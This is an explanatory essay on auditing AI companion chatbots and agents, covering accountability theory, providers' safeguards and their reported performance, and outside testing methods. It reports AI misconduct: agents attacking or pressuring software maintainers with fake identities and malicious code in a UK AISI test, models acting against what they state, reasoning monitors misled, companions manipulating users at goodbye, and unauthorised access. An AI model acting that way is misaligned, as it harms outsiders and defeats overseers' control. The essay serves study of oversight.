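# Auditing AI companions and agents and holding their providers to account

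## What companions, agents, audits and accountability are

A companion chatbot (or companion) is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, through tools, accounts or other software, with limited human direction at each step. A companion can harm someone who trusts what it says, and an agent can do harm with the access it has been given. The provider, which is the company that develops the model or product, mostly responds by building in safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. It mostly designs, tests and reports on those safeguards itself. An alternative or supplement is to let outsiders check the system and to hold an identified person or company responsible for what the system did.

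### Companions and agents

A sixteen-year-old might talk most evenings to a character in a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI. The app stores what he types, so the character can ask on Thursday how Wednesday's exam went, and after some months he may think of it as a friend. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define companions more broadly, as any AI system that provides companionship to a person, whatever its designer intended. They note that people also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for social support. Their definition depends on how people use a product. A statute needs a tighter definition, because lawmakers have to specify in advance which companies it covers.

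*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a company's customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have disclosed. The people harmed in such a case may never have used the agent or known that it existed.

Products are increasingly both companions and agents. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) uses the term "agentic AI companions" for companions with lasting memory, timers that wake the model while the user is away, unprompted messages, and connected tools. Developers had already built these mechanisms for general-purpose agents, and they provide much of what a continuing relationship needs. Without memory, the character can't recall earlier conversations, and without a timer, it can't write first.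 The paper compares the code of companion and assistant projects across twelve open-source repositories and finds the same mechanisms used for different purposes. In the assistants, an unprompted message had to be useful, while some of the companions could send one without any task, and one could send a greeting just because there had been a long silence.

They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified companions. One let her companion order takeout as long as it asked her to confirm at the end. Another cut her companion's permissions to read-only after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. A third had to demand the deletion of a forum post in which her companion disclosed her occupation. All ten were women recruited through one social media platform, and nearly all considered themselves to be in romantic relationships with their systems.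 The interviews show that a companion can spend money, damage data and publish private facts, but not how often commercial companions do so, because the researchers could not inspect commercial code.

Companions are already common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information with it. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use led to loneliness, or something else caused both. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey by the youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults across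 11 countries had an AI companion. Most of these users found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Knox and colleagues cite a higher figure for the United States, a 2025 Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Some of the gap probably comes from wording, since people may be more willing to admit to "interacting with an AI companion" than to "using AI as a companion".

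Personal agents have spread less. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people by the firm Channel V Media, in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 1,442 Australian adults by the market research firm Conjointly. In that survey, 26% would consider a personal agent, 51% would not, and half would not let one do any of ten common tasks without checking first. Only 25% approved of an agent adding items to a shopping list. Both surveys come from commercial firms, and both count users but leave out people affected by someone else's agent, such as the customers in the email example.

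### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. In their scheme, accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach that verdict. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

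The email shows why the distinction between auditing and auditability matters. Suppose the company investigates, and its records contain the customer query and the sent message. They omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with altered content, and that a human approved the second attempt. The investigators may audit well, but they cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around one. The system lacks auditability, and diligence after the fact cannot supply it. Nian and colleagues' main claim is therefore that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

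Good records don't guarantee accountability, because a company could keep a perfect record that nobody has the right to see or any reason to act on. The definition in *Auditable Agents* is limited here because it stops once the auditor has a verdict and a responsible component, which may be a piece of software. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, goes further with an older definition from the study of government. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes it, separates being held to account from sharing information voluntarily.

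By that standard, a provider that publishes a long safety report is still not accountable, because the report gives no particular body the power to question it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar test, asking whether a forum can request information, discuss it and impose sanctions, and concludes that too much of today's AI fails. Kun applies the test to the AI itself, which seems wrong, at least for practical purposes, because a chatbot can generate an explanation of its conduct but has no money or licence to lose. Accountability is better understood as an arrangement in which an identified person or company must explain a system's conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

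The auditor does not have to be the one who imposes consequences. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An AI auditor with no power to punish can play the same role if a regulator, a court or a large customer acts on its findings.

### Five questions about any accountability arrangement

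Accountability is a relation defined by who answers, to whom, for what, on what evidence and with what consequence. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) list similar elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and hold that the relation exists only when all five are present.

To apply the questions to the teenager, suppose he writes one night that he wants to hurt himself, and the character continues the role-play as though he had said nothing.

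| Question | The companion and the teenager | The agent and the email |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The operator (the company that makes the app available), perhaps also the provider of the underlying model | The company that deployed the agent, the employee it acted for, or the provider |
| To whom? | The boy and his parents, a regulator, a court | The customers in the records, the company's management, a data protection authority |
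| For what? | The replies that night, and the design behind them | The disclosure, and the permissions that allowed it |
| On what evidence? | The stored conversation, with the model version and settings in force | An ordered record of queries, drafts, blocks, approvals and the sent message |
| With what consequence? | A forced change to the product, a fine, damages | The same, or withdrawal of the agent's access and loss of a contract |

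The first row poses a problem because several parties contribute to each outcome. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers of the base model, integrators who build prompts and tools around it, deployers who put the resulting system to use, and overseers. One option is to name the accountable party in advance. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that this party may not be directly responsible for the harm. Others may designate a corporate officer, for example, because of that person's wealth, rank or ability to explain.

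Companions complicate this further because users may not look for a human party at all. One woman whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had programmed her companion's wake-ups herself, yet she insisted that it decided in the moment what to do after waking. Someone who thinks that way about a harmful message will blame or forgive the character before thinking of the company.

In *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), the forum, or the party owed an explanation, includes users, people the system harms, operators and regulators. In the office case, the harmed customers were not the user, and an outsider raised the alarm within a day. The teenager is both user and victim, is fond of the character, and may be the only person who sees the conversation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes an accountability process that starts only when the forum becomes aware of a failure.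 Relying on complaints will therefore work worse for companions than for office agents.

Agents and companions also differ in the standards an auditor can apply. A company can require approval before an agent sends any message containing customer data, and a computer can check a good record against that rule. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check, and even then they allow three outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record omits something the auditor needs to decide. No similarly clear rule determines when a fictional character should drop the fiction and respond to a boy in distress. An auditor of companions has to set criteria that involve judgement, and the operator can dispute them.

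Researchers have paid the least attention to consequences. Chaturvedi and colleagues coded their studies by the aspect of accountability each one addressed, and found disclosure and oversight most often and enforcement and redress least often. Consequences include more than punishment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* treats improving the system as a key outcome, and adds that parties can also learn from seeing others called to account.

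### Kinds of audit

An audit is a structured check of a system or a company against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. A provider can audit its own product, which gives it the best access to the system but also the strongest reason to want a favorable result. A customer can also run the check, as when a bank tests an email agent for a month before giving it access to real accounts. Or a third party can do it, independent of both the provider and the operator. Customer checks may be fairly effective for office agents, since companies that buy software have staff and bargaining power. They hardly exist for companions, whose customers are individuals, many of them teenagers, so if the operator's own checks are poor, only a third party is likely to notice.

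Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. Nian and colleagues cite a framework by Mökander and colleagues that separates governance, model and application audits. A governance audit examines a company's procedures, including its policies, assigned roles and risk assessments. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, supports this type of audit by setting requirements for a company's AI management system. Accredited outside bodies can certify that the company meets them. A model audit tests the model apart from any particular product. An application audit covers the deployed product as a user would meet it, with its prompts, memory, timers and filters.

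A company can pass an audit of its procedures and fail one of its product without lying to anyone. For example, the operator of a companion app might have a written policy that unprompted messages stop when a user asks. A named manager owns the policy, a risk committee reviews it every quarter, and an impact assessment is on file. The auditor of procedures checks all this, interviews the staff and issues a certificate. A second auditor tests the model by asking it in several hundred conversations to stop writing first, and it agrees each time. The product auditor installs the app, talks to the character for a week and makes the same request. Two days later, the character sends her an unprompted message saying it has been thinking of her.

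The fault lies in the software around the model. A timer triggers the model with a prompt that omits the user's request, and the app sends whatever the model outputs. This case is invented, but Feng and colleagues found a companion add-on with a similar design, dylan-heartbeat, which pushes any output to the user's phone unless the model produces an explicit marker for taking no action. In the projects they read, a refusal binds the system only if code enforces it rather than a prompt merely requesting it, and a user cannot tell from the conversation which is the case.

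Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the same weakness in general terms. A running system may have diverged from the intentions recorded in the company's documentation, and a governance committee can meet regularly without any record that it has ever changed a deployment decision. They also give the best reason to keep auditing procedures. Providers alter weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, so a product that passes an audit in March may behave differently in April. An auditor who looks only at the product will not find out whether the company's procedures require anyone to test it again after such a change.

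## What built-in safeguards do and what they leave unproved

Providers build several safeguards into a companion or agent because each one misses some cases. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described the safeguards in ChatGPT, its general-purpose chatbot. Some apply to the text of a conversation, and others to the user's account or the length of the session. Agents can also have a safeguard that holds back an action until a person approves it.

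### What each layer does and how it fails

The first safeguard is training, in which the provider shows the model examples of good and bad replies until it tends to produce the good kind. Training therefore acts while the model is writing. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to answer someone in distress with sympathy and a suggestion to seek help. But training produces only a tendency, and it may not cover a danger that nobody thought to include. In an example OpenAI gave, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have missed the danger and reinforced his belief by exploring it with him.

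The operator's instructions are text that the model receives before the user's first message, specifying, for example, which character to play and which subjects to avoid. They put the operator's policy into effect, whether it is good or bad. Knox and colleagues cite internal rules at Meta that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children, so a chatbot could have harmed a child while following the rules perfectly. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, the public learned of these rules because Reuters uncovered the document.

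A classifier is a separate program that scores text for danger and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. An input classifier runs before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the finished reply before the user sees it. OpenAI blocks replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. It has acknowledged that some replies got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

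A lower threshold would catch more messages that show suicidal thoughts or intent, but it would also block more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain such signs. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would find 450, miss 50 and flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. A company that can't accept so many false alarms has to raise the threshold and miss more people in danger.

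When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI trained the model to do this, so a referral can fail whenever the training does. Even after a correct referral, the person in distress still has to make the call, and the provider may never learn whether they did. As of August 2025, OpenAI used human reviewers for conversations in which a user planned to harm others, and it could report imminent threats to the police. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of concern for users' privacy.

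ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is active, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a paper from the American technology think tank ITIF. Users it judges to be minors get a version with more filters, and adults it misjudges can verify their age with a selfie. A minor it mistakes for an adult has little reason to complain, so the company is less likely to hear about these errors, which are the more dangerous kind.

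OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions, but users can keep chatting. A teenager who talks to a character all evening in ten-minute sessions might never see one.

Permission prompts ask a person for approval just before an agent sends a message or spends money. They fail if the person approves out of habit, if the prompt shows too little to judge by, or if the user has turned prompts off so that the agent can work alone. They also protect only the person who receives them. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force the maintainer to reconsider. A prompt might have let the agent's owner stop the post, but it would not have given the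 maintainer a say.

### How well the chatbot safeguards perform

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company repeated this to Gizmodo in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, while the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine were suing it over his death. This weakness matters more for companions than for most chatbots because companions are made for long conversations.

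Two months later, OpenAI published figures for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested the new version and the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Automated graders scored the replies against OpenAI's own descriptions of good behaviour. Clinicians separately compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms |
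|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Compliant replies, August version | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| Compliant replies, October version | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| Undesired replies as rated by clinicians, October version against GPT-4o | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 39% fewer (677 replies) |

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT users is a large number of people. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reports more than 800 million users a week, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.

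OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so we can't conclude that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply. For real traffic, it gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in replies that did not fully comply. That could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the published figures don't show which is closer. If each of the 1.2 million people had received one reply that mattered, 84,000 a week would still have received a poor one in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

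OpenAI did or organised all of this measurement. The clinicians came from a network it assembled, and members of the same network also wrote ideal replies for it. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore measures compliance with one company's policy, on questions where clinicians quite often disagree.

OpenAI explained in its documentation for GPT-5.1, the next version, that its test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models. Such tests should be good at showing whether a new model continues an old mistake, but are probably worse at finding mistakes that no earlier model made.

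OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of hard cases. The following May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe replies for suicide and self-harm cases within one long conversation. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests or measures. The May figure also lacks a baseline. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, leaving two in five unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten unsafe.

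The May update also addressed danger that emerges over several separate conversations. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. This change seems sensible, since the earlier safeguards could miss a warning from a previous conversation. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model that month, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases across conversations improved by 39%. Again, this figure comes from OpenAI's own tests and is given without a baseline. All these results concern one general-purpose chatbot, and outside researchers have had to test dedicated companion apps.

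### An agent test with the filters off

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

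In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

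UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution. The incident therefore tested trained behaviour with most other safeguards missing, and it does not show how often a released product would do the same.

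A model's answers can differ greatly from its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They added statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such statements, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with sixteen statements. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

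Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they also said that attacking would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. Still, anyone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking about its conduct would have received reassuring answers.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and no other model in more than 8%. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. The drop may be real progress, but the later models also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came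 from this recognition. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but its reasoning for not going through with an attack was mostly about practical obstacles, so its score may reflect a lack of means more than restraint.

Released models have cyber classifiers, which might have blocked some of this. Providers also use monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these may work less well. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and a monitor that reads this claim may not flag the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic similarly concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents.

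### The case for relying on safeguards

Despite these failures, only a built-in safeguard can act at the moment of harm. When the teenager with the companion app writes at night that he wants to hurt himself, the app replies within seconds, and probably nobody else will see the conversation. A classifier can stop a dangerous reply, and a trained model can write a better one. An audit can at best lead someone to improve the safeguard before the next teenager writes.

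Safeguards also work at a scale no outside body could match. No regulator could read the conversations of 1.2 million people a week, and most of those people would not want it to. Providers can also improve safeguards quickly, changing a threshold or the wording of a crisis message in days. Retraining takes longer, but OpenAI released its updated model on 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the version it replaced, and reported that compliance on the psychosis test had risen from 27% to 92%. In a post that September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI had promised parental controls within a month.

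ITIF adds that a vague legal duty to prevent harm could make things worse, because companies may protect themselves by blocking helpful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and a chatbot is available when a counsellor or parent is not. ITIF prefers targeted requirements, such as crisis referral, together with parental controls and shared industry standards.

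These arguments rule out replacing safeguards with audits, but they give much less reason to trust that a particular safeguard works. ITIF cites Meta's newer policy, which bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, as an example of self-regulation to build on, but Meta's earlier internal rules were also self-regulation.

### When one company sets, measures and reports the standard

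The provider decides what counts as a failure. Some of the harm that critics attribute to companions never appears in a single bad reply. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) lists missing guardrails as only one of three layers of harm, alongside addictive design and disruption of children's social skills. Knox and colleagues describe users who feel guilty about deleting a companion, and companions that claim to be hurt at the prospect. A classifier that looks for suicidal intent would miss such a message. OpenAI does measure emotional reliance, which covers part of this. A company whose income depends on attachment has less reason to measure emotional reliance, and its product can get a perfect score on tests that leave it out.

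The company that chooses the standard also measures its product against it and decides which results to publish. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had cut poor replies in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October it disclosed that the August version had complied with its standard in only 27% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. Both figures can be true, because the October test was new and deliberately hard. A parent who read the August post had only the favourable figure. In Bovens's terms, the company was both the actor and the forum, and nobody else was in a position to ask for the unfavourable one.

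The provider can also change the safeguard afterwards without telling anyone. OpenAI wrote that it would keep adjusting when break reminders appear. In August 2025 it said it was tuning its blocking thresholds, but it didn't give the old settings or the new ones. In October it warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. These changes may well have been improvements, but any of them could put an outsider's test results out of date. Companies can be more open than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a later model, has a dated change log. Six days after publication, the company added a warning there that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

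None of this requires companies to be dishonest. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the 27% figure and the statement about long conversations. Companies that publish nothing look better only because nobody can see their results. Honest companies also make mistakes when they check themselves. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, and also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes.

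Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that the company's first search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August because it was assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. METR had not yet reported anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

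## How companion chatbots are tested from outside

Outside testers of companion chatbots usually get no help from the provider. They rely on behavioural tests, which judge a system by its replies or actions without looking inside it. Testers can send fixed messages, have a language model play the user, use the app themselves, or read conversations that real users have donated.

### Scripted messages

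In the simplest test, the tester writes a set of messages, decides what a good reply to each would contain, sends the messages to every product in fresh chats and scores the replies. Every product receives the same messages, so the scores are easy to compare and another team can repeat the test. But a script can't adapt to the replies, so if the chatbot asks a question, the next message may make no sense. These tests therefore often stop after one reply, and would miss the weakness OpenAI admitted to, in which safeguards degrade as a conversation gets longer.

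*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges of casual chat, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, looking for six manipulation tactics, including making the user feel they were leaving too soon, hinting at something worth staying for, and role-playing physical restraint.

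| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for five of the six apps. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. Across all six, the share is 374 of 1,200 goodbyes, or 31%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas, puts the share at "over one-third", which is true only without Flourish. These are shares of goodbyes rather than of conversations. In three sets of real chat logs that the researchers examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated.

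The researchers also ran experiments to test whether such replies keep people chatting. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got a neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

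### Simulated users over many turns

A language model can also play the user for the whole conversation. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers in four steps:

1. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios. Each had an opening message, facts for the teenager to reveal later and a description of a safe reply.
2. The clinicians chose points where the teenager could behave differently, for example by accepting or declining an offer of help. This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions.
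3. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, fitting each message to the chatbot's last reply.
4. A second language model graded the conversation against 22 criteria, one at a time.

Two versions of a scenario shared the same conversation until the teenager's behaviour differed, so the researchers could isolate the effect of that behaviour. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness. In a test that stopped at the first reply, the refusal would have counted as a success.

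The researchers ran 32,555 conversations, about half of them with an added instruction that told the chatbot the user was a teenager and how to treat one. The failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. The rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk was 52% either way. These rates are strict and aren't the share of conversations that went wrong, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. Clinicians found the simulated teenager mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked it.

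Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through programming interfaces, which bypass much of the software that surrounds a model in an app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions instead. The team came from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, and the research organisation FAR.AI, and no vendor took part. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, using six invented users who had suicidal thoughts or an explicit suicide plan. A language model flagged harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging professional care.

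Between 85% and 92.5% of conversations with Character.AI had at least five flags, depending on the character, as did 76.7% of those with Replika. Among general-purpose chatbots, the share was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, so recognising danger did not stop it from making things worse. The results can't show whether the companion apps did badly because of their models, their instructions or their product design, and they cover only the versions that were public between May and July 2026.

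A companion chatbot may respond differently to a new user than to a long-term one. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, therefore had their simulated users make small talk with Replika about family, work and hobbies before raising anything risky. In 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten. Brief small talk is still a poor substitute for a year of use, and the length of a conversation seems to matter. *CompanionSafe* (2026) reports that risks increased over many turns across ten models, and that models with strong overall safety could still fail on harms specific to relationships.

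### Researchers posing as users

Apps also influence people through buttons, price screens and notifications, which testing a chatbot's replies doesn't cover. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) joined the companion apps Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as new users in November 2025. For each app, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The researcher created an account and a character, tried the free features, bought a subscription, tried the paid features and then went through the steps for cancelling. The script also included breaks of 4 and 25 hours, to see what the app sent during them. For the second and third rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently and then compared their annotations.

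The team made 575 annotations, of which 276 recorded dark patterns, designs that steer users towards choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. Another 171 recorded features that made the character seem human. Paradot, for example, said it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the user tried to view them. The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". One message per app can't show how often characters reply this way, but Nomi's reply is consistent with what De Freitas and colleagues found using 200 messages per app.

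The counts are a poor basis for ranking the apps. Replika had 50 dark patterns in the two main categories and Paradot had 31, but a tiny "X" beside a large subscribe button is weighted the same as a hidden price. Annotators also disagreed on 12% of the patterns that fitted no existing category, often because they could not decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. A walk-through documents well what every new user encounters, but it can't show how the app treats someone who has reached a high "relationship level" after six months.

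### Donated conversations

Using real conversations avoids the question of whether a simulated user is realistic. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from two sources. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 553 transcripts, of which the researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. Another 386 transcripts came from a study in which 110 people talked every week for four weeks to GPT-4.1 with memory of earlier sessions.

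A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from behaviour which choices a system favours. Overall, its predictions were nearly the same as those from simple counting.

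When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions, and for inner distress the share of its replies that asked questions fell by about 8 points a week. It increasingly set limits or referred users elsewhere, but seldom challenged their beliefs. A test on the first day would have missed these changes. It is less clear whether they did any harm, because the study didn't track how users fared.

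People choose which conversations to donate, and someone ashamed of a conversation will probably keep it private. The donors also differed from the participants in the four-week study, so some of the gap between platforms may reflect differences between their users. The transcripts also did not include the settings of the Character.AI characters.

Even a complete transcript can't establish whether a companion's claims about itself are true. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked such claims against user ratings, memory logs and source code for Lita, a companion they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to strengthen a memory whenever a new observation matched an old one. The software looked for matching words by splitting sentences at spaces, but Japanese is normally written without them, so it never found a match and two of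 the three memory layers never built anything up.

One of those layers held observations about the users. It discarded 73.6% of these observations, and kept the smallest share for the people who talked most. Users still gave Lita a middling score for understanding their interests. They rated its recall of past conversations higher, and the layer responsible for recall did work. Only one of the nine agreed that talking with them had changed Lita.

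The builders had the logs and the code, so this was not an outside test, and it involved only nine colleagues. But it identified a fault that the other methods could hardly have found. Rauh and colleagues saw apps advertise "infinite" memory. An outside tester could disprove that claim by catching the character forgetting something, but could not tell from the chat whether the character had forgotten one thing or a whole mechanism had never run.

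### How many conversations a test needs

Most of the failures described so far are common enough to find in a few hundred conversations, but rare failures take many more. Suppose a companion goes badly wrong in 1 conversation in 5,000. The chance that 1,000 independent test conversations all go well is about 82% (4,999/5,000 raised to the power of 1,000). A tester would need about 15,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If the companion has 10 million conversations a week, 2,000 of them will go badly wrong at that rate.

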